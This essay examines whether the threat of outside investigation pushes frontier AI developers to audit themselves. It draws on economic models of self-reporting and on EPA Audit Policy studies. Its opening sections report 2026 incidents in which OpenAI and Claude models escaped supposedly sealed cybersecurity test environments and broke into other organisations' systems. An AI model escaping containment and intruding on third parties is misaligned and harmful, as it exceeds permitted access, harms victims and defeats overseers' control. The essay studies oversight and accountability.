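# Does the threat of outside investigation make AI developers audit themselves?

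## What the question means and what would count as an answer

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 of its past test runs. It did so after a rival, OpenAI, disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three break-ins by Claude, and that the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

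Anthropic's account mentions no order from a regulator and no inquiry into the company, but its managers could guess what might follow if a victim or a journalist traced one of the break-ins first. The question is whether such an expectation makes AI developers look for their own failures, and when it is enough without a fine or court order. This matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because much of the evidence about what their systems do is in logs that only they hold. A government that wants those logs read can send its own people, or it can let the company read them first and step in only if the company does the job badly. The second approach should cost the public less, but it depends on companies really looking.

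### Auditing, investigating and disclosing

An outside investigation is an inquiry into a developer's conduct or systems led by someone the developer does not employ. The threat is the developer's expectation that such an inquiry will follow if it does nothing. A developer can expect this even if no one has announced an investigation.

An internal audit is a developer's own systematic check of its systems, records or controls, made without knowing in advance that something is wrong. In an incident investigation, the developer starts from one known failure and looks for its cause and extent. Anthropic's search began as an internal audit, since the break-in that prompted it was another company's, and became an incident investigation within a day. The distinction matters because an audit is harder to explain than an investigation. A company has little choice about investigating a failure that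 a victim or customer already knows about, and almost any theory of how companies behave predicts that it will. An audit takes staff time, and its best possible result is finding nothing wrong.

In an external audit, outsiders check the company against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding definition, in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

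Self-disclosure means telling a regulator, a victim or the public about a failure before outsiders have established it. It can be unclear whether a statement qualifies. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* recounts that Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems on 16 July without naming a culprit, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. Whether OpenAI's statement counts as self-disclosure depends on how much Hugging Face had already worked out.

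### Who does this inside a company

The Three Lines Model, from a professional association called the Institute of Internal Auditors, is a standard way to divide these jobs in corporate governance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train, test and ship models. The second line is specialists in areas such as security, law and compliance, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is the internal audit function, a standing team that takes no part in core operations and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside all three lines.

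The third line exists because directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method.

Schuett points out that "internal audit" can therefore mean either the standing team or any audit that insiders carry out. An audit in the broad sense can come from any of the three lines, and the line it comes from affects how much weight it deserves. Anthropic published its July findings under the name of its Frontier Red Team, whose own transcripts were part of the material the company later searched. That looks more like people close to the tests reviewing them than like a third-line check.

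The first and second lines usually investigate incidents, since the engineers and security staff have the logs and know how to read them. The third line, internal audit, can get involved afterwards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes ad hoc reviews that auditors start after a shock such as a safety incident. These take six to eight weeks and give the board limited assurance, less than a full audit would. Senior management and its lawyers normally decide whether to disclose an incident, but in grave cases the board decides.

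Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that employees can access training data and intermediate versions of a model, while an outside auditor often sees only the finished product's outputs. This advantage is the practical case for wanting companies to investigate themselves, whatever their motives.

When Schuett made his proposal, he judged from public information that frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. By December 2025, Gomez and colleagues had found security certificates and outside tests of particular model capabilities, but "little evidence" that assurance covered company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. These frameworks are policies in which developers commit to safeguards as their models grow more capable.

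Some developers are now building their third lines. OpenAI's job notice *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* describes an audit team that is building its function "from the ground up". The job is in the finance department, and its duties range from treasury and payroll to regulatory compliance. The team is also expected to assess technology and cybersecurity risks, but the notice lists no work on model evaluations or safety frameworks. An audit team like this might never examine the kind of test record that Anthropic searched.

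Formal rules put only weak pressure on developers to audit themselves. Under Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories agree to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but Gomez and colleagues note that the commitment does not specify who does the assessment. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, and in August 2026 it proposed giving newly listed companies five years to set one up instead of one, according to *IPOs* (2026). Nasdaq proposed a similar rule but withdrew it, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its share offering, as Revell reported in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork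 as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (2026), so the New York rule does not apply to it.

### Three kinds of outsider

Outside investigators differ in how they get at the evidence, and therefore in what a developer has to fear from them.

Regulators and prosecutors can demand documents and testimony within their legal powers, and a company that refuses risks a penalty for the refusal alone. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in other industries in *Outsider Oversight* and found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rough guide to risk, because agencies lack the capacity to inspect everybody. A developer that hears of no complaint may reasonably think an inspection quite unlikely.

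Contracted evaluators investigate a developer only at its invitation. Anthropic says its recent agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that both sides can agree to extend. This access is generous by the field's standards, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. Even so, an invited investigator can lead a company to expect that someone will read its files, and that may be enough to make the company read them first.

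Journalists, victims and independent researchers cannot compel a developer to cooperate or count on being invited in. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) note in *AI auditing* that auditors without a contract struggle to get the information they need and are exposed to retaliation from the company. But these outsiders can publish without permission, and their complaints often prompt regulators to act. Victims also have evidence of their own, which the others lack. Hugging Face, for example, did not need OpenAI's permission to examine its own servers.

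The literature does not classify hired evaluators consistently. Birhane and colleagues would class METR as an internal auditor, because they count anyone under contract to the developer as internal. Schuett counts only members of the organisation as internal and treats METR as external. Employment is the more useful criterion for studying threats, since a developer can dismiss an employee for an unwelcome finding but can only end or decline to renew a contractor's contract.

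Laws can also differ on who investigates first. Under complementarity, an outside body may act only where those with first responsibility are unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies this rule between that court and national courts. Such a rule needs a genuineness test, a standard the outside body uses to tell a real investigation from one meant to shield those under investigation. Under direct enforcement, a public authority investigates and penalises without waiting for the company to investigate itself.

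### Looking, looking thoroughly and telling

Asking whether a company audited itself combines three questions that can have different answers: whether it looked for problems, whether it looked thoroughly, and whether it told anyone what it found.

It is easiest to establish that a company looked, since a search has a starting date and somebody ran it. It is much harder to establish how thorough the search was, because that depends on which records the company included, how often the search method misses things, and whether the searchers had reasons to miss them. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant files, was quick but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Nobody outside the company could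 have known about the gap from the July announcement.

Outsiders currently have few ways to certify that an audit is thorough. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

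Disclosure can be partial. A company may tell only a victim, tell a regulator in confidence, or tell the public in terms too vague to check. A threat of investigation can easily get a company to take one step but not the next. A developer that fears an inquiry might run a narrow search so that it has something to show, or search very carefully and then share the results only with its lawyers. A penalty for what the search finds could lead the developer to confess early or to avoid looking.

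### The problem of proof

A developer that audits itself soon after an outside investigation becomes more likely may have planned the audit anyway. This is less of a concern for frontier developers than for banks, because few of them have had this kind of standing internal audit function. A bank's auditors might have reviewed the same file that quarter regardless. The concern will grow as developers build internal audit functions of their own.

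The first thing to check is timing, using the date a company began its search rather than the date it announced it. OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July. The two-day gap makes coincidence unlikely, and Anthropic itself gives the disclosure as its reason. But this shows only that the disclosure mattered, not why. Developers could learn from it both that outsiders would now be watching for escapes of this sort and that such escapes happen. The second fact would give a developer good reason to search even if it feared no one. A company's stated reason doesn't settle the question, because a company that acted from fear would have every incentive to call it diligence.

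Other causes were at work in the same weeks. On 1 June Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration for its share offering (Anthropic, 2026), and a company about to sell shares wants to find bad news before its investors do. When Anthropic published its findings on Thursday 30 July, the White House had until that weekend to draw up a voluntary framework for advanced models, Straight Arrow News reported. Some security specialists suspected that Anthropic simply saw the attention on OpenAI as an opening to talk about its own mistakes. Pressure can also come from the market. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Fortune (2026) that business customers, insurers or investors might be the ones to insist on audits.

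The share offering had been under way for seven weeks when the search began, so it cannot explain why the search began when it did, though it may well have raised the stakes. The publicity motive explains the announcement better than the search, because a company has to look before it knows whether it has anything to announce. The explanation that holds up best is that the company learned from a rival's accident. This also fits the scope of the first search, which covered the same failure OpenAI had reported, in which models reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests.

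Separating the effect of fear from the effect of learning requires comparing developers who heard the same news but had different amounts to fear from outsiders. If the more exposed developers search sooner and more widely, that suggests the threat matters; if all of them search about equally, learning is enough to explain it. Where a company searches first is also evidence. A company that fears investigation should start with failures that left traces in other people's systems, where somebody else might find them, while a company that only wants to prevent a repeat should care just as much about failures that no outsider could discover. However, the break-ins of 2026 were both dangerous and traceable, so either motive would have led a company to search the same files. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and the amount of outside scrutiny each received was not random. Industries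 with many more firms and a longer history of inspection allow better comparisons, but those comparisons are not about AI.

The last difficulty is that a developer that never looked for problems, one that looked and found nothing, and one that found something and kept it quiet can all leave the same public record. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official who worked on AI strategy: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." Allen worried that nobody knows how common such break-ins are. Any count of self-audits has the same gap, because the audits that become public are mostly those that developers chose to disclose. A rise in disclosures after a scare could mean that more companies are looking, or that the same number are looking and more of them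 have decided it is safer to say so.

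## Theory: when a threat is enough to make a company look for its own failures

Economists worked out most of the theory of self-auditing in the 1990s, when American companies were complaining that regulators used the companies' own environmental audits to fine them. None of this work is about AI, but the companies were in much the same position as a frontier AI developer, because they could find their failures more easily than anyone else could and the findings could hurt them.

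### Confessing what you already know

The simplest case is a violator that already knows about its violation and only has to decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that it will confess if the certain penalty for confessing is no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the full penalty is $500m and the chance of getting caught is 30%, staying silent costs $150m on average, so a violator that cares only about the average cost will confess if the penalty for confessing is $150m or less.

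This kind of discount is called leniency, and it need not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose $150m whether or not it later confesses. The enforcer saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and violators who dislike risk can pay a fixed penalty instead of risking a larger one. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the enforcer still investigates people who report nothing, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to confess.

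Robert Innes, an economist at the University of Arizona, identified further advantages of self-reporting. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001), Innes pointed out that a company that has confessed can stop spending money on concealment. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (1999), a company that confesses also cleans up straight away, whereas one that keeps quiet cleans up only if the authorities catch it.

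But Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when some violators are much easier to catch than others, the best scheme should aim for confessions from those at high risk of being caught rather than from everyone. An AI developer's risk of being caught varies from one failure to the next, so the same reduction in penalty for self-reporting could lead it to disclose a break-in at another company but not cheating on an internal test.

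### Why looking can be a bad bargain

This assumes that the violator already knows about the violation. A company that has to search for its violations faces a harder choice. The Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1m in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) recount the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and say that the department would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

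*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) sets out the general form of the problem. Under strict liability, a company is responsible for every wrong its employees commit, however careful it was. Monitoring employees reduces what the company expects to pay by deterring some wrongs, but also increases it by making the government more likely to learn of the wrongs that still happen.

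*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which the second effect outweighs the first. Without monitoring, employees commit five wrongs and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, employees commit three, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. It will therefore not monitor, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less worthwhile.

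A developer searching old test logs may be in a worse position than the company in this example. Stockbrokers may behave better when they know their calls are recorded, but searching old logs can't deter failures that have already happened. The developer takes on the extra exposure without the savings unless the search leads to a repair that prevents the next failure.

An audit can turn up liabilities that nobody suspected. Investigating a known incident often carries less of this risk. Arlen and Kraakman note that if a company's responsibility for a failure is already obvious, finding out which employee caused it doesn't add to the company's liability.

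Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored itself. If a company pays only when it failed to monitor, and the expected fine is twice the cost of monitoring, it saves money by monitoring. But a company that has met this duty pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has less reason to prevent harm or to cut back a dangerous line of business. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed rule, with a high penalty that is greatly reduced for companies that monitor and report but remains substantial even for those that do everything right. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and they might decide badly, but Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly defined duty leads to some monitoring, while strict liability may lead to none.

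Arlen and Kraakman model a company that polices misbehaving employees, whereas Pfaff and Sanchirico model one that doesn't know about problems in its own operations. That company must decide whether to look for problems and then whether to fix what it finds, and one fine cannot get both decisions right. Suppose the regulator has a 15% chance of discovering a $100m harm if the company hasn't looked and a 30% chance if it has. With a fine of $333m, a company that has looked expects to pay $100m, which equals the harm, so it fixes whatever is worth fixing. A company that hasn't looked expects to pay only $50m, so it has too little reason to look.

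The direct solution is to double the fine for companies that did not look, but a regulator usually cannot see whether they did. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest inferring it from things the regulator can see. Disclosure is one, since a company can't prove a violation that it never found. Another is the way the violation came to light. Audits leave documents, so a regulator that finds a revealing document has some evidence that the company looked, and should charge it less. In their example, 70% of the audited companies that get caught are caught through such documents, against 20% of the others. Fines of one and a third times the harm when there is a document, and eight times when there is none, then make both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with one and a third.)

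Their last proposal, which they call inverse negligence, adds a fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. Criminal law usually punishes a company more if it knew about a harm, so a company may choose not to look for its failures. The fine directly targets this deliberate ignorance by punishing the company for not having known.

Disclosure is an imperfect sign that a company has looked honestly for its failures, because the company might admit minor ones in the hope that inspectors will then not investigate the serious ones.

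### Persuasion with a penalty in reserve

Regulators have other threats besides fines. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that an agency can rely mostly on persuasion if companies know that it can take much harsher measures. Their enforcement pyramid arranges the agency's responses by severity, with the mildest and most common at the base. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a version in which the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and, at the top, suspending or revoking the company's licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it cooperates.

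Part of the argument comes from game theory. J. T. Scholz modelled the regulator and the company as players who each gain by exploiting the other but both lose if both do it. Tit-for-tat does well in such games. A player using it cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the other side cooperates again. Braithwaite reached a similar strategy from a different view of people. He thinks executives have a law-abiding self as well as a profit-maximising one, so a regulator that always punishes them wears down their willingness to obey the law, while one that always trusts them invites exploitation.

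An enforcement pyramid needs intermediate penalties. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, because the penalty is too drastic for most offences. The station knows this, so an unspoken threat to "cooperate or else" does not frighten it much.

The theory's boldest claim is that persuasion at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid works better when the penalties at the top are more severe. Braithwaite got the idea from a survey of 96 Australian regulators, in which a group with enormous powers, including the central bank, almost never used them. He acknowledged that the survey could not measure how well these agencies did their jobs. His own television example suggests that some of them held back because their powers were too drastic to use. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the claim as a general rule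 about human conduct, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle. Regulating a company is very different from confronting an uprising, but Braithwaite had similarly warned that heavy punishment can breed an organised culture of resistance in business.

An outside investigation with no penalty behind it is like an enforcement pyramid without the severe penalties at the top. Braithwaite expected that removing those penalties would leave less room for self-regulation. Whether he is right about AI developers depends on how much the investigation itself harms them, and a small model helps to show how much harm would be enough to make them audit themselves.

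### The company's choice in numbers

Suppose a company does not know whether one of its systems has already failed and harmed somebody. Let q be the chance that such a failure exists, and p the chance that outsiders will find it if the company does nothing. If they find it, the company loses F, which covers fines, lawsuits and the eventual repair. An audit costs c and always finds the failure if there is one. Repair then costs r, and the penalty if the company discloses the failure itself is s.

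Auditing and disclosing costs c + q(r + s) on average, because the company pays for the audit every time but for repair and penalty only when it finds something. Not looking costs qpF. The company therefore audits and discloses if

c + q(r + s) < qpF.

Suppose q = 0.2, p = 0.3, F = $500m, c = $5m, r = $10m and s = $20m. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. Auditing costs 5 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) = $11m, and not auditing costs 0.2 × 0.3 × 500 = $30m. The company therefore audits, and would keep doing so until p fell to 0.11, where the two costs are equal.

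Without leniency, a company that confesses pays the full $500m, so auditing and disclosing costs 5 + 0.2 × (10 + 500) = $107m. The company could also audit and keep quiet, but the audit would leave behind search results, emails and employees who know about any failure it found. If these raise the chance of discovery to 0.6, keeping quiet after an audit costs 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 500 = $65m.

| What the company does | Average cost with leniency | Average cost without leniency |
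|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $30m | $30m |
| Audits and stays silent | $65m | $65m |
| Audits, repairs and discloses | $11m | $107m |

Without leniency, the company's cheapest option is not to look for its failures (deliberate ignorance). Doubling F would not change this. The cost of not looking would double to $60m, but the costs of the other two options would rise to $125m and $207m.

The company would still audit itself with less leniency than in the example. With the other numbers unchanged, it audits whenever the disclosure penalty is below $115m, or 23% of the full loss. Kaplow and Shavell's violator, facing the same odds, would confess at a penalty of up to $150m. The $35m difference is the average cost of finding and repairing one failure. At q = 0.2, a company needs five audits on average to find a failure, which cost $25m, and the repair adds $10m.

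Leniency also largely answers the complaint that an audit gives prosecutors a road map. Audit records add risk only for a company that audits itself and doesn't report what it finds, and the company in the table would never choose that when leniency is on offer. *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen, 2000) reached the same result with a fuller model, built to evaluate the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

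But Friesen also found that no company audits if the chance of inspection is zero, however generous the leniency. Inspectors who miss violations have to inspect more often. If they overlook half of all failures, they have to inspect 22% of companies to reach the threshold of 0.11. Some audits are too expensive for any threat to bring about. In the example, an audit costing more than $94m would not be worth it even if outsiders were certain to find every failure.

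Friesen would waive the entire penalty for a company that audits, corrects and reports, while Arlen and Kraakman would keep a substantial charge. They disagree because Friesen assumes the chance of a violation is fixed in advance, so leniency can't make companies careless. The small model here also fixes q in advance, so it makes leniency look better than it is. A developer that expects to be forgiven for whatever it finds may spend less on preventing failures.

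### When investigation is the only penalty

Most of these papers treat the fine as what a company fears. In Friesen's model, an inspection that finds nothing does the company no harm. But Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, mention that real inspections take staff time away from other work and require tests that companies have to pay for. A developer under investigation may also lose customers, and it loses control over how and when the public hears the story.

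The model can be run without fines by setting s to zero and replacing F with K, the whole cost of being investigated. Auditing then costs 5 + 0.2 × 10 = $7m, and not auditing costs 0.2 × 0.3 × K, so the company audits only if K is more than about $117m.

Staff time and legal bills would rarely come to that much, but damage to reputation might, since a company worth $100bn would need to lose only 0.12% of its value. So under this model a threat without penalties could work, but it would probably work best on companies whose reputation with customers and investors is worth a lot. A small developer that few people have heard of could have an equally dangerous AI model and much less reason to look for failures.

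The required K also rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely, because it equals the $35m cost of finding and repairing one failure divided by p. An investigation costing $58m is enough at p = 0.6, but it has to cost $350m at p = 0.1.

### The conditions for an effective threat

For the threat to be enough, outsiders must be likely to discover the failure. They may be likely to discover one failure but not another at the same company. With the original $500m loss, a failure that outsiders would discover only 5% of the time costs the company $5m on average if it doesn't look, less than half the cost of auditing.

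If no penalty follows the investigation, the investigation itself must hurt the company for the threat to work. A brief inquiry that accepts whatever the company hands over adds little to K, as does one whose report nobody reads.

The threat of investigation gives a company reason to search for its own failures only if searching first prevents the investigation or makes it much milder. The $117m figure optimistically assumes that a company that comes forward escapes investigation altogether. If disclosure still leads to an inquiry one-tenth as costly, the cost of a full investigation (K) has to exceed $175m. If the inquiry is three-tenths as costly, no value of K is large enough, because the company would be exchanging a 30% chance of the full cost for the certainty of paying 30% of it. Outsiders who want companies to search must therefore treat those that come forward more leniently than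 those they catch, and the less likely they are to catch a company, the more lenient they must be.

This is difficult to arrange when the outsiders include journalists and customers, who have promised nothing. Even regulators may be unsure how to interpret a self-report. Toffel and Short point out that it can look like an admission of wrongdoing or a gesture of cooperation, and that companies with good reputations may have the most to lose by it. They call one possible reward an "inspection holiday", a period of reduced scrutiny after a company reports itself.

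The company must also believe the threat. Suppose a regulator could revoke a licence, which would cost the company $5bn, but the company thinks there is only a 1% chance that the regulator would do so after finding a failure. The expected cost of not looking is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 5,000 = $3m, and the company ignores the threat. If the company instead faces a $500m fine and thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator would impose it, the expected cost rises to $24m, and the company audits. This is Braithwaite's argument for the middle of the pyramid. To keep its threats believable, an agency also has to keep inspectors it may seldom need. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare this to maintaining an army in peacetime, and think that people who praise self-reporting for saving money tend to forget the expense.

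### What the model leaves out

The company in the model cares only about money, but some staff at a real company will want to know what its systems have done, and the company itself may value finding a failure because the next one could be worse. If finding and fixing a failure is worth more than $35m to the company, it will look even if no outsider ever would. An outside threat can still help such a company. Arlen and Kraakman observe that employees may doubt that management will check on them or report what it finds, and that a suitable penalty on the company makes management's promise to do so believable. They argue that hiring outside investigators helps less than one might expect, because the company can withhold information from them or privately persuade them to be lenient.

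Legal privilege lets a company keep certain documents out of evidence. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, 21 American states had extended some form of it to environmental audits by 2000. In the example, perfect privilege would keep p at 0.3 for a company that audits and says nothing. Its costs would fall from $65m to $35m, but not looking would still cost only $30m, so the company would need some other reason to audit.

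Quiet repair can be that reason. In the model, the harm has already happened, so a repair does not remove the company's exposure. But if the failure is a flaw that has not yet hurt anybody, fixing it may leave outsiders with nothing to find. Auditing and quietly repairing the flaw then costs $7m, while disclosing it costs $11m even with leniency. The threat leads the company to audit itself but not to disclose what it finds, so nobody outside learns that the threat worked.

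Real audits also miss some failures. In the original example with leniency, a perfect audit saves the company $24m before the cost of the audit, and one that catches half of all failures saves $12m. Raising the share caught from 90% to 100% saves only another $2.4m. A company guided by this calculation will often stop at a fairly quick search, even when the failures it misses would seriously harm other people.

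Finally, q is the company's own estimate of the chance that it has had a failure, so a rival's disclosure can change it suddenly. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 3% chance that its models have escaped a test. Looking costs $5.9m on average and not looking costs $4.5m, so it doesn't look. Then a competitor announces an escape from a similar test, and the developer raises its estimate to 20%. It now audits, even though p, the chance that outsiders would catch it, hasn't changed. If the news raises p as well, the two increases multiply, because the average cost of not looking is q times p times F.

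## Studies of other regulators: inspections, leniency and publicity

In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began offering this kind of leniency under its Audit Policy, which Friesen modelled. Toffel and Short count nearly 3,500 facilities that used the policy between 1997 and 2003, enough for researchers to test some of the theory.

An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by skipping tests. The other, which the agency calls the gravity component, is punishment. The Audit Policy can cancel the punishment but not the recovery. If it cancelled both, a company could profit by breaking a rule on purpose and then confessing, as Stafford (2007) explains in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*

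To have the whole punishment cancelled, a company must find the violation through an audit or a similar routine check that no law or permit requires. It must report the violation within 21 days, before anyone announces an inspection or gives notice of a lawsuit, and normally correct it within 60. It must also cooperate with the EPA and take steps to prevent a repeat. The agency excludes violations that caused serious harm, and those that closely resemble another at the same facility in the past three years. These conditions are only guidance for the agency's staff, so a company that reports a violation has no enforceable right to leniency.

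Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that meets every condition except the one about routine checks still has 75% of the punishment cancelled. A company that finds a violation by chance can therefore use the policy without an audit. This complicates the research, because the EPA's records show which companies disclosed violations but not which companies looked for them.

### Inspections and disclosure

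The EPA sometimes threatens companies openly. Through its compliance incentive programs, it invites companies in one industry or region to check themselves and report what they find. Toffel and Short quote its letter urging small steel mills to come forward "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills".

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them with one of these programs. Facilities were also more likely to report violations if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed.

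Stafford found a similar pattern in hazardous waste. She checked the EPA's list of facilities that disclosed a violation of any kind in 2001 against roughly 631,000 facilities that handle such waste, and found 325 matches. Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to be among them.

But 325 is small compared with the likely number of violators. Inspectors visited only 3% of the facilities that year and found violations at about a third of those. They tend to go where they expect violations, so the rate elsewhere was probably much lower. Even if only one facility in twenty had broken a rule, there would have been more than 31,000 violators, of which about 1% disclosed. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since almost 90% of the facilities had gone five years without an inspection, and the company in the earlier worked example stops auditing once its chance of being caught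 falls below 11%.

By contrast, Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations. He compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. He inferred that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

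The choice of comparison group could explain much of this disagreement. Regulators find many violations by inspecting, so the companies they catch are likely to include an unusual number that they inspect often. Companies that disclosed violations could look lightly inspected by comparison, even if inspections prompted them to disclose.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10,000 companies are breaking a rule and inspectors visit 1,000 of them often. Of those 1,000, 4% (40 companies) disclose and inspectors catch 40% (400). Of the other 9,000, 1% (90) disclose and inspectors catch 5% (450). The often-inspected companies are then 31% of the disclosers but 47% of those caught. A researcher who compared disclosers with caught companies would conclude that inspections discourage disclosure, even though frequent inspections quadruple the disclosure rate in this example.

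This may not be the full explanation. Toffel and Short describe a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel that also used companies caught by regulators as the comparison group, but only for violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. That study did find more disclosure in industries and regions with frequent inspections. This may be because it measured inspections across an industry or region, and that rate depends much less on whether inspectors caught one particular company.

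Another difference is that Stretesky compared companies, while Short and Toffel compared facilities. A telephone company with hundreds of sites may decide at headquarters to audit all of them, and the inspection record of any one site would help little in explaining that decision.

In the studies that found an effect, badly run plants could have received more inspections and also had more violations to disclose, without the inspections causing the disclosures. Inspectors try to visit the facilities most likely to have violations, and a facility can disclose a violation only if it has one. Short and Toffel's finding about compliance incentive programs is less open to this objection because the EPA often chose the targets by industry or region, but it could still have chosen industries it knew had compliance problems.

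The evidence as a whole makes it likely that inspections lead companies to report more of their own violations. The evidence that inspections make companies look for violations is weaker, because a company that has just been inspected might report only what it already knew.

### Paperwork and pollution

The EPA often measured the success of the Audit Policy by the number of violations that companies reported. In a 1998 newsletter, it highlighted 600 of them. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511, all failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The other 89 were failures to have plans for preventing diesel spills.

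In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico checked whether GTE was typical. They obtained the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared these violations with those the EPA had found by its usual methods.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by standard EPA enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
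| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

A reporting failure can be serious, for example if a fire crew doesn't know what is stored in a burning warehouse. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines to gauge seriousness, using the amount the EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, $17,800 per violation in the agency's ordinary administrative cases, and more than $500,000 in cases that went to court. The gap was often wide within a single law. Under the main hazardous waste law, the average was $468 for disclosed violations and $20,537 for violations in administrative cases.

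The Audit Policy's own design could produce this result. Take a company that knows about a violation carrying a total fine F, of which a share x is punishment. If it confesses, it pays only the recovery part, (1 − x)F. If it keeps quiet and the EPA has a chance p of finding out, it expects to pay pF. Confessing is therefore cheaper when

p > 1 − x.

Whether a company gains by confessing depends on how much of the fine is punishment, not on the fine's total size. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, while the punishment would have been $2.38m, or 98% of the total. It was better off confessing if it thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of catching it. A factory that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved a lot. If recovery of those savings makes up half of its fine, it is better off confessing only if it thinks it is more likely than not to be caught.

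Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown of the fine for seven other Audit Policy cases. Recovery made up 2% or less of the total in five of them, which fits the explanation. But all these companies confessed, and nobody has the same figures for companies that didn't.

Several other explanations are possible. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak. People living downstream may sue a company that admits to an illegal discharge, and the EPA can't waive their claims, but they generally can't sue over a paperwork failure that has been corrected. The exclusion of violations that caused serious harm must keep out some of the worst cases. And companies may have found leaks and repaired them without telling anyone. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that such unreported repairs might well count as a regulatory success, though they would never appear in the EPA's files.

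They also speculate that some companies confess to minor violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones, a tactic they call a "red herring".

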